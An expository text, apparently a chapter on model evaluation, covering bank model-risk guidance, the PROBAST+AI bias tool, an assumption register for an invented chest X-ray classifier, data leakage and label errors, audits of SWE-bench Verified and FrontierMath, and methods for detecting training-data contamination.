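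A validator can review a model's conceptual soundness largely from documents, but outcomes analysis requires observed outcomes, which can take years to arrive for a ten-year loan. The design review is therefore the main evidence about how the model would perform in conditions that haven't occurred yet.

The agencies also want what they call "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Without that standing, others in the bank could ignore their objections. The agencies don't require the validator to come from outside the bank. They hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. A validator employed by the bank is less independent than one with no stake in the result,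 since the bank profits from the model. An outside evaluator tends to have no stake in the model, but also no power to make the developer change it.

Many banks buy their models, and the vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies maintain that the same principles apply, and that sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and then monitoring it and analysing its outcomes. They don't explain how a bank can understand development data that it has never seen. The bank can send the vendor written questions, and it can compare the model's outputs with its own customers' behaviour without access to the code. But this comparison covers only the conditions that the bank has experienced. A hospital that buys the X-ray classifier is in much the same position.

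The SR 26-2 guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI (such as language models) or agentic AI.

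### PROBAST+AI

In medicine, the corresponding procedure is *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025), a questionnaire for reviewing studies of models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. It updates a tool from 2019. It has 16 questions about developing the model and 18 about evaluating it. Both sets cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome (the condition it predicts) and analysis.

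The two sets of questions lead to separate ratings because the development questions concern the quality of the model, while the evaluation questions concern the risk of bias. This is the risk that the reported performance systematically differs from the true performance. Either rating can be good when the other is poor. For example, a careful evaluation can give a trustworthy score for a badly built model.

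The assessor answers each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and some questions also allow "not applicable". "Yes" is always the reassuring answer. The assessor then rates each domain as low, high or unclear. A "no" signals a possible problem but doesn't automatically make the domain's rating high, so the assessor has to judge how much it matters. The following examples apply one evaluation question from each domain to the X-ray classifier.

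One question in the participants domain is whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative dataset. If the developer took a random sample of emergency patients and left out a few unreadable images, the answer is "probably yes" and the rating can be low. If the developer instead chose patients with obvious pneumonia and patients with clear lungs, the answer is "no" and the rating should be high, because the dataset lacks the doubtful cases on which a classifier makes most of its mistakes. A related fault is common. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Models in Radiographic Image Analysis* (2026), a review of models that detect failing hip and knee implants, reports that most of the studies used balanced datasets, for example with one failed implant for each intact one. Its reviewers, who used the 2019 tool, rated 90% of the studies high or unclear for participants.

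One question about predictors is whether each input would be available when the model is used. The X-ray passes, because the model is used after it is taken. But suppose the developer had also included a record of whether the patient received antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe these after reading the X-ray, so the record exists for past patients but not for a new patient whose X-ray is waiting to be read. The answer would then be "no", and an assessor could hardly rate the domain anything but high, because this is a form of leakage and the published score is for a model that no hospital could use.

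For the outcome, the assessor must judge whether people determined the right answer without using the predictors. For the invented claim the answer is "no", because three radiologists labelled each case from the same image that the classifier reads. If the claim is that the classifier detects pneumonia, the assessor should rate this domain at high risk of bias, because the radiologists and the classifier will both miss a pneumonia that doesn't show on the image, and the classifier's "no pneumonia" will be counted as correct. If the claim is only that the classifier agrees with radiologists about what an image shows, their reading is the proper standard, and the assessor could rate the risk low despite the "no".

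The analysis domain includes a question about class imbalance, where one answer is much rarer than the other. Developers sometimes duplicate the rare cases in the training data to give the model enough of them to learn from. The assessor checks whether the evaluation used data without such a correction. When 8% of patients have pneumonia, half of those the classifier flags have it. In a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, 92% of those flagged would have it. An assessor who found only this second figure in a paper would answer "no" and have good reason to rate the domain high.

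After rating the domains, the assessor judges the study overall, again with some discretion. For example, a study without any external validation may be rated at high risk of bias for analysis. Moons and colleagues allow the assessor to change the overall rating to low if the developer used a large dataset with some form of internal validation and the other three domains raise no concerns. The assessor also rates applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use, because even an unbiased study can be about the wrong patients.

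### Results of reviews that used PROBAST+AI

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the 2026 reviews described here, covering 84 studies with 235 models. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reviewers rated 64 of the studies (76%) as having a high risk of bias in how they developed models, and 50 (66% of those that had evaluated a model) as having a high risk of bias in the evaluation. The faults included too few patients, poor handling of missing data, unsuitable validation methods and choosing predictors by testing them one at a time. Only 46 studies had checked calibration.

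Lei and colleagues also found that 36 of the 84 studies drew mainly on versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive care patients. An assessor rating one study at a time would not notice this. It is an example of what the bank supervisors call aggregate risk, where several models depend on the same data or assumptions and can all go wrong at once.

Two smaller reviews also gave mostly high ratings. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (Sun, Che and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that use phones and wearable devices to detect conditions such as depression around childbirth. It assessed development and evaluation separately and rated 12 of the 15 assessments (80%) high, mainly because of small samples, limited validation, missing data and possible overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data. *The role of artificial intelligence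 in the diagnosis and prognosis* (2026), which covered brain scans after head injuries, rated all 10 prediction studies high.

These proportions can't be compared directly because the reviewers used different rules. Lei and colleagues rated a domain as high risk if the answer to any of its questions was "no" or "probably no", which is stricter than the tool requires. Under that rule, the X-ray classifier would be high risk because of its image-only labels, whatever its developer claimed.

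Two reviews of models that predict which women with diabetes in pregnancy will later develop type 2 diabetes differ widely in their ratings of risk of bias. Yimer, Belsti and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, covered 19 studies with 20 models, only one of which had been externally validated. Their abstract describes the risk of bias as generally low, but the body of the paper rates 15% of evaluations as high risk and gives the share rated unclear as 80% in one place and 45% in another. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* (2026) rated all 10 of its studies as high risk.

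Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of studies, since the second review covers only AI. The reviews also used different rules for combining domain ratings. In the second review, every study had at least one domain at high risk of bias, which was enough for a high rating overall. Yimer and colleagues rated the analysis domain high in 40% of their studies but rated only 15% high overall. Under the second review's rule, their overall figure would have been at least 40%. Readers should therefore check the answers to the individual questions before relying on a reviewer's overall rating.

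### An assumption register for the X-ray classifier

To estimate how much accuracy a hospital could lose, which a rating doesn't show, an evaluator can keep an assumption register. This is a table that lists each assumption behind a claim, the evidence for it, a test that could refute it and the consequence if it is false. The register below is for the invented claim of 92% accuracy. In the test of 1,000 patients, the classifier found 48 of the 80 who had pneumonia and correctly cleared 872 of the 920 who didn't. The details of the developer's documents and the buyer's hospital are also invented.

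| Assumption | Evidence for it | Test that could refute it | Accuracy if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 8% of the buyer's patients have pneumonia | 8% of the test patients had it; no figure for the buyer's | Diagnose a random sample of the buyer's patients | 89.6% if 15% have it; 84.4% if 30% do |
| Leaving out unreadable images makes no difference | The developer left out 50 images, in addition to the 1,000 | Diagnose those 50 patients by other means and run the classifier on their images | 87.6% if it gets all 50 wrong |
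| The radiologists' labels match the disease | Three radiologists labelled each image; nobody checked them against other evidence | Compare the labels with CT scans for a random subset | 87–97% if 5% of the labels are wrong |
| The buyer's scanners produce similar scores | The test covered two scanner types; the buyer also has a third | Compare the share of patients flagged on each scanner | Still 92% if scores fall so low that it flags nobody |
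| The classifier doesn't use traces of the portable scanner, which staff use for the sickest patients | None | Compare sensitivity on portable and fixed scanners | 90% where those traces are absent, if 20 of the 48 detections depended on them |
| No test patient is also in the training data | The developer's statement | Match coded patient numbers | 91.1% on the remaining patients, if 100 overlap and it got them all right |

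The last column takes a little arithmetic. For the first row, accuracy is 94.8% minus 34.8 percentage points times the share of patients who are ill, so each 10-point rise in prevalence lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points. For the labels, correcting a wrong one turns a right answer into a mistake or a mistake into a right answer. If 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, correcting them can change accuracy by at most 5 points in either direction.

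The row on scanners shows why the evaluator should add a column for sensitivity. A classifier can stop flagging anyone and still have 92% accuracy, and the one that Chapagai and colleagues tested at Stanford nearly stopped flagging anyone for fluid in the lungs.

Assumptions can also fail together, and the combined loss of accuracy is then not just the sum of the separate losses. A winter emergency ward may have more pneumonia cases and also use portable scanners differently. If 30% of its patients are ill and sensitivity falls from 60% to 35% because the scanner traces no longer help, accuracy drops to 76.9%. Adding the two separate losses from the table would give an accuracy of about 82%.

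An evaluator can use the register to decide what to test first. Checking the prevalence needs only a modest sample of patients and could reveal a loss of more than 7 points. Matching patient numbers also takes little effort, but in this example even a considerable overlap changes the result by less than one point. The portable scanner deserves early attention because the documents contain no evidence about it.

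Real chest X-ray systems depend on similar assumptions. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) lists the dataset's make-up, the standard used for the right answers and the imaging technique among the factors that may affect performance. Evidence about labels is often limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Aortic Arch Calcification on Chest Radiographs* (2026), a review of systems that look for calcium deposits in the main artery, found that some studies described their labelling incompletely, which limited confidence in the labels.

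### Objections to design review

A review can show that a claim lacks support, but not that the model fails. If a developer tested the X-ray classifier only on a balanced dataset, a hospital can't tell from the published figures how many of its own flagged patients would have pneumonia. The classifier might still work well there. Bias can also go in either direction, as Moons and colleagues point out, so a high risk-of-bias rating doesn't prove that the published score is too high.

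Reviewing a model's design gives hospital staff a record of what the model depends on, which helps them recognise which changes call for a new test. This is useful even if the hospital has measured accuracy on its own patients, because that test can't cover next winter's patients or a scanner that the hospital hasn't bought yet. For present conditions, a good test largely removes the need to know how the developer chose the training data.

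Missing documentation is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues describe a conference paper that reports 98.7% accuracy at identifying the risk of depression after childbirth, the highest figure in their review. The paper didn't name the wearable devices, and it gave too little information about how its authors had measured depression or validated the model. These omissions don't prove an error, and a reviewer using PROBAST+AI would answer "no information", which tends to lead to an "unclear" rating. Some reviewers are harsher. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* (2026), which covers tools for appendicitis in children, rated a domain "high" if the missing information bore directly on validity.

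Both approaches have a drawback. If missing information is rated only "unclear", a developer who admits to a fault gets a worse rating than one who conceals it. If it is rated "high", a sound model with poor paperwork gets the same rating as a bad one. The choice between the two ratings matters less to a buyer, because the seller is the one making the claim. A hospital that can't find out how the developer tested the classifier has no more reason to rely on the 92% than if it had found a mistake.

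Raters may also disagree. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which drew on 139 systematic reviews, found low agreement between raters who used the 2019 version of the tool. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), two raters who couldn't see each other's answers gave the same overall rating to 30 of 31 studies, but their kappas on some domains were only 0.38 and 0.47. Raters can agree that a study is high risk but disagree about why, because one fault is enough for that rating. In that review, the lack of an external test set was enough by itself, so "high" could mean a serious error or only that nobody had tested the model on external data yet. Raters can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on how to answer the ambiguous questions and by publishing the reason for each answer alongside it.

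Moons and colleagues selected their questions through three rounds of surveys and a meeting of experts. This shows that specialists consider the questions important, but not that models with better ratings perform better in new hospitals.

### Language models

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for systems outside the guidance. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a plan to request public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but argues that the agencies should not have removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they challenge such models, and that each bank will have to work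 out its own answer.

General-purpose language models are hard to review partly because a review of conceptual soundness starts from a statement of purpose, and these models have no single purpose. Their developers often haven't disclosed the training data, so an assessor would have to answer "no information" to many of the 16 development questions in PROBAST+AI. There is also no obvious population that the training text should represent.

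A narrower claim is easier to review. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read referral letters and mark the urgent ones. This task has a population of letters, a right answer for each letter and a time at which the model must respond. Moons and colleagues recommend using only the evaluation questions when a study tests an existing model, and most of those 18 questions apply to this task. The assessor can ask whether the letters were representative, whether doctors judged urgency without seeing the model's answer, and whether the evaluators chose suitable measures. The question about leakage becomes one about contamination, which outsiders can rarely answer without the developer's help.

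The register for such a system would need a few rows that the X-ray classifier's doesn't. One assumption is that the provider won't change the model while keeping the same product name. Another is that the test uses the same harness as the hospital, since a different prompt can change the answers. If several agents work in sequence, a further assumption is that each can cope with the mistakes of the one before it, and reviewing each agent separately provides no evidence for that.

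## Auditing training and test data

Several assumptions in the register for the X-ray classifier are about data, for example that no test patient is also in the training set. The only evidence for this in the documents is the developer's statement, but an evaluator with the data and code can check it.

Auditors check the data for wrong labels and for leakage, which is information used in training or model selection that the model won't have in real use and that inflates its test score. For large models trained on text and images from the web, they also check for contamination, meaning test items or near copies of them in the training data.

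### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathers 22 papers that found leakage in 17 scientific fields and sorts the errors into eight types. The table's examples about high blood pressure, tissue images and autism are real cases from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Type of leakage | Example |
| --- | --- |
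| No test set | A developer calculates accuracy on the same X-rays that trained the classifier |
| Pre-processing training and test data together | A developer copies the rare pneumonia images to balance the dataset and only then splits it, so copies of one image land on both sides |
| Selecting features on all the data | From 5,000 blood measurements, a developer keeps the 20 that best predict illness among all patients, including the test patients |
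| Duplicates | A public collection contains the same X-ray twice, and one copy lands in each set |
| Illegitimate features | A model that predicts high blood pressure has drugs for high blood pressure among its inputs |
| Temporal leakage | A model trains on hospital admissions from 2021 and takes its test on those from 2020 |
| Dependence between training and test cases | A model meant to predict gene mutations in new patients takes its test on other tissue images from its training patients |
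| Sampling bias in the test set | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest |

The last type is closer to poor sampling than to a leak, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work didn't count it as leakage. They include it because it also inflates scores through correlations that don't hold in the population the claim is about. Evaluators can fix duplicates or a forbidden input by deleting them and rerunning the test, but to fix missing borderline cases they have to find new patients.

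Dependence between training and test data is easy to miss because the program still runs normally. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a paper on drones that recognise gestures, lists warning signs that the same people appear in both sets: unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and hardly any confusion between classes. An easy task produces the same signs, so comparing the identities of the people in the two sets is safer.

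Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers. They also keep a running list on a Princeton website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In May 2024, it listed 41 papers reporting errors in 30 fields, with 648 affected papers in total. One review of studies that predict court decisions and other legal outcomes accounts for 156 of the 648. The totals also depend on judgement. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint of the same title included all 62 papers from a radiology review, while the running list includes 16.

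The figure of 648 is a count, not a rate. Twenty of the listed reviews also give the number of papers they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share in single reviews ranges from 15% to 100%. Researchers probably review a field for errors when they already suspect some, which would make 55% too high for science as a whole. However, most reviewers only read the papers without running the code, so they will have missed some errors.

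### Predicting civil wars

For their own audit, Kapoor and Narayanan chose research on predicting civil wars from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Several papers claimed that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), were far better at this than logistic regression, a much older method that gives each input a single weight.

A search of 124 papers found 15 that predicted civil war and used a separate test set. Twelve of the 15 had published their complete code and data. Four of these 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models outperformed simpler ones.

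Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used a test set that was missing more than 95% of its values, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that learned from the training and test data together and used the outcome, war or peace, as an input, so the filled-in values depended on the right answers. For example, the filled-in figures for agricultural exports fell in a narrow range for peaceful cases but not for wars. A random forest can learn to recognise a narrow range but logistic regression can't, so the error helped the random forest more.

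Kapoor and Narayanan simulated this error with one variable and found that a random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more of the data.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in training data from the first paper. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake by including input variables that encode the outcome, such as another research team's count of civil wars in progress.

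Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the first three papers by filling in the missing values again without mixing training and test data. For the fourth, they removed the variables that revealed the outcome and replaced four others that a war can change, such as population, with earlier values. The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression in their re-runs, before and after these corrections. The figures are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

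| Paper | Complex model, with leakage | Logistic regression, with leakage | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The advantage almost disappeared. In Wang's paper, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and it reversed (0.77 against 0.80) when the models were trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones. In the last paper, predicting "the same as last year" is right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than either model.

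The corrected figures are not good estimates of how well anyone can predict civil wars because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor one even without leakage. Complex models might do better with better data, but the re-analysis shows that these four papers give no good reason to think so.

According to the preprint, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, which seriously limits design reviews that rely on documents. Even experts who looked closely missed one. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing data incorrectly, but two published critiques of their work overlooked this, and the team's revised code still contained the error. Wang, who wrote one of the critiques, had reused the faulty data.

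Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions about possible leakage. They found that the sheet would have exposed all four errors, but these were cases they already knew about. They also acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

### How much leakage inflates a score

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added one error at a time to otherwise correct tests. The experiment used eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits, and held all three fixed within each comparison. Adding copies of 20% of the test cases to the training data raised the AUC by 1.5 percentage points on average. Using the test labels to choose features raised it by 1.9 points. Replacing a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its members raised it by 2.4 points if that average included test cases.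 This last gain was 5.9 points when categories had about two members and 0.6 when they had about fifty, because one test label has less effect on the average of a larger group.

Including the test inputs with the training inputs when rescaling the data, or when filling gaps with the median, is a common mistake, but in both cases it made almost no difference.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found much the same on 2,047 datasets. Errors like rescaling changed the AUC by at most 0.005 when tested on their own. Trying several configurations and reporting the one with the best test score added 0.040 on average and inflated the result on 92% of the datasets. Picking the best of ten random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run, added 0.045, but this effect disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 cases. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, mixing past and future data added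 0.023.

Both papers are single-author preprints. They study data in tables, so the sizes they report may not carry over to images or text. Sharma also created two of the errors by adding meaningless variables.

Filling in missing values did no harm in Sharma's experiment, where 20% of the values were missing and were replaced with medians that didn't depend on the outcome. It ruined the civil war results of Muchlinski and colleagues, where 95% were missing and the program that filled them in had access to the outcomes. An auditor therefore learns little from the name of a processing step, and should trace whether the test labels could have influenced the inputs or the choice of model.

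### Re-analyses from 2025 and 2026

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) re-examined models that predict how tightly a potential drug binds to a protein. Most of these models are trained on a database called PDBbind and tested on a benchmark called CASF. Each case is a protein with a small molecule attached. Graber and colleagues compared every test case with every training case by the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the molecule and its position in the protein. They found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49% of the test cases.

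To test how well copying alone could perform, they wrote a program that averages the answers of the five most similar training cases. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, which was competitive with some published deep-learning models. After they removed the matches and other redundant cases from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.653.

Graber and colleagues then retrained two published models on the reduced data. Pafnucy's score fell almost to the level of the lookup program's, while GenScore's fell much less. They couldn't retrain most of the other leading models because the developers hadn't released the code, the instructions or the data. The paper therefore shows that models can score well on the benchmark by copying, and that one well-known model benefited greatly from this, but not how much the rest did. The researchers also have a stake in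 the comparison because they introduce their own model, which kept its high score.

The filter removed about 12% of the training cases, so a model retrained on the rest may get worse just because it has less data. An auditor can separate this effect from that of removing those particular cases by also retraining with the same number of cases removed at random.

Comparisons between studies give weaker evidence that leakage inflates reported accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) scored published studies for leakage and found that those with more leakage tended to report higher accuracy. It treats this as clear proof of inflation, but the studies also differ in other ways. Only re-running the same model with the leakage removed can show how much of its score came from leakage.

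### Wrong labels

A wrong label in the test data can make a right answer count as a mistake. Suppose there are two possible answers, a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, and the model's true accuracy is $a$. The measured accuracy is then

$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

The first term covers right answers with right labels. The second covers wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. With 98% true accuracy and 5% wrong labels,

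$$m=0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.05=0.932.$$

Of 1,000 cases, the model gets 980 right, but 49 of those have a wrong label and count as mistakes. One of its 20 real mistakes also has a wrong label and counts as right. The measured score is 932 out of 1,000, or 93.2%.

An evaluator who knows $e$ can recover the 98% by reversing the calculation, $a=(m-e)/(1-2e)$, but only if the wrong labels occur at random. Without that assumption, the true accuracy could be up to 5 points above or below the measured score, as in the assumption register, which gives a range of 88.2% to 98.2%.

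How the labels were produced suggests which end of the range the true accuracy is nearer. Typing errors are unrelated to the image, so the formula for random errors should be roughly right. If tired radiologists missed faint pneumonias that the classifier found, the true accuracy is higher than the measured one. The true accuracy may well be near the lower end when the training and test labels come from the same flawed process, such as software that misreads a certain phrase in radiology reports. The classifier can then learn the software's error and be scored as correct for repeating it.

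Random errors in the test labels also limit the score. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model scores only about 95%. A model that scores clearly higher must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, either because it has learned their pattern or because it was trained on them.

Evaluators should relabel a random sample of all the cases, not only the model's apparent mistakes. There are fewer apparent mistakes to check, but their labels are not representative. In the example, 49 of the 68 apparent mistakes (72%) have wrong labels, compared with 5% of all cases. Rechecking only these cases can also only raise the model's score, because it misses wrong answers that the test counted as right.

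### Errors in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

The same difficulty affects the best-known audit of a language model benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. The score depends on whether this change passes tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In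 another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the task described, and 5.1% had other problems.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because a model often failed them, so flawed problems were bound to be common among them. The 16% is a minimum for the whole benchmark because the audit didn't check the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research institute's own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Three developers had reviewed every problem when OpenAI created the set in 2024, but flawed problems evidently still got through.

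A model that solved every problem except the 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

The opposite error is passing a bad solution. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed the automatic tests. It reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Maintainers can refuse working code because it is badly written, so a refusal doesn't always mean the tests graded the change wrongly. But an audit that covered only failed problems would not have found these cases.

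OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited it too, using software that examines the models' attempts for signs of faulty tasks.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. This percentage doesn't measure how far off earlier scores were, because an error in a problem that every model failed may change nothing, while a wrong reference answer causes correct solutions to be marked wrong.

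### Searching for contamination in the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test items. To find exact matches, a program splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks them up in an index of the training text. For images, it can compare digital fingerprints of the files.

An exact search hardly ever reports a match that isn't there. It can still raise false alarms about contamination, because a test question may quote a law or a famous poem that appears on thousands of websites. It also misses translations, paraphrases and programs with renamed variables.

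To find near matches, the auditor converts every item into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers, and flags pairs that are closer than some threshold. A looser threshold finds more altered copies, but also more pairs that only share a subject. The error rates depend on the threshold and the data, so no general figure exists. An auditor can measure the miss rate by planting paraphrased test questions in a copy of the training data and counting how many the search misses. The auditor can also estimate the share of false alarms by checking a random sample of the flagged pairs by hand.

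The measure of similarity has to suit the subject. Graber and colleagues found pairs of cases that look alike in three dimensions although their proteins have quite different sequences, so the usual comparison of sequences would have missed them.

After searching the training data for test items, the auditor can score the model separately on matched and unmatched items. A much higher score on the matched items suggests that contamination helped, but those items may be easier. For instance, famous problems are more likely to be on the web and may also be simpler than obscure ones.

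### Testing for contamination without the training data

Outside evaluators usually have access only to the model, not the training data, but they can check whether the model can reproduce test items. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns, and another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced a full fix from the problem's identification number.

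OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. As with a score higher than the wrong labels should allow, this suggests that the model may have seen the answers in training.

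Reciting a long, specific text is strong evidence that a model has seen it. But OpenAI gives no error rates for the procedure. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. A model can also guess a short repair from a good description. An evaluator could estimate how often the procedure gives false alarms by asking the same kinds of questions about problems written after the model's training ended, which it can't have memorised.

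A model that recites nothing may still have seen the test, because models can benefit from text they can't repeat word for word. OpenAI also isn't independent, since two of the three models belong to its competitors. But it published examples that readers can judge, and its own model did no better than the others.

Membership tests try to identify whether an item was in a model's training data. They rely on the model behaving slightly differently on items it was trained on, for example by assigning them higher probability. In *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared such tests on models that handle both images and text. Each comparison used 1,000 items from the training data and 1,000 others.

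Nine of the tests use only a model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues' own method, GradAudit, needs access to the model's parameters. It calculates how training on an item would change them, since items the model has already learned from tend to produce steadier changes. It also needs some items the auditor knows to be inside or outside the training data.

In the table, "found" is the share of training items that a test detects when it wrongly flags 5% of non-training items. For the output-based tests, the table shows the best result of the nine, so an auditor who had to choose one test in advance would probably do worse.

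| Model | Outputs only: AUC | Outputs only: found | GradAudit: AUC | GradAudit: found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.61 | 23.5% | 0.67 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP | 0.62 | 10.9% | 0.81 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM | 0.56 | 6.9% | 0.87 | 49.2% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.64 | 12.9% | 0.66 | 13.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.51 | 6.1% | 0.64 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, after extra training on medical images | 0.59 | 10.7% | 0.80 | 14.5% |
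| Qwen2-VL, after extra training on fashion images | 0.91 | 65.1% | 0.93 | 66.8% |

In the last two rows, the researchers had just trained the model further on 1,000 items, which makes the traces easier to detect. The results for BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med may be too good, because the items from outside the training data came from a different collection of medical images, and the results could partly reflect differences between the two collections.

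These rates are too poor to judge single items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 benchmark questions were in MiniGPT-v2's training data. GradAudit would correctly flag about 22 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so only about a third of the flagged questions would be contaminated.

The auditor can still estimate the overall share, in the same way as a hospital can infer the frequency of an illness from the frequency of a finding under label shift. If GradAudit flags 6.65% of the questions, the contaminated share is

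$$\frac{0.0665-0.05}{0.215-0.05}=0.10.$$

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true share could be from 1% to 19%. This estimate also assumes the two error rates are the same on the benchmark as on the data used to measure them. With the best output-based test, the margin would be wider than the whole range from 0 to 100%.

### Is a test out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

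Researchers could tell fairly easily that a test was out-of-distribution (OOD) for classifiers trained on the photographs in ImageNet, because a test made of sketches, for example, was new to them. But CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, where sketches are common.

Finding no copies of the test items in the training data doesn't show that a test is out-of-distribution (OOD). A sketch drawn yesterday can't be in CLIP's training data, but many similar sketches may be. If they are, the test is free of contamination but still not OOD.

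Two studies tested how much the similarity between training and test images matters by removing images and retraining. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are. The retrained models did worse on some tests but still performed well overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted the images by style instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the paper concludes that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation.

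The two results are compatible because removing only the closest matches to a set of test sketches leaves plenty of other sketches to learn from, while removing every drawing leaves none. CLIP apparently doesn't need near copies of the test images, but it does need images of the same general kind. Anyone who calls a test OOD should therefore say how it differs from the training data, for example in style, subject or place.

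The same problem is harder with language models because many developers don't disclose their training text. In experiments by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, clothing reviews were a new population for a classifier trained on book reviews. The training data of a language model trained on the web very probably includes both kinds of review, so clothing reviews would probably not be a new population for it.

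Training and test data also overlap in some medical benchmarks. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined models that answer questions about digitised tissue slides, many of which come from a public cancer collection called TCGA. It compared case numbers and found that, on two benchmarks, the models with the highest reported accuracies had trained on more than 90% of the test cases. Several later models were evaluated on one of these benchmarks as an external test, with no mention of the overlap.

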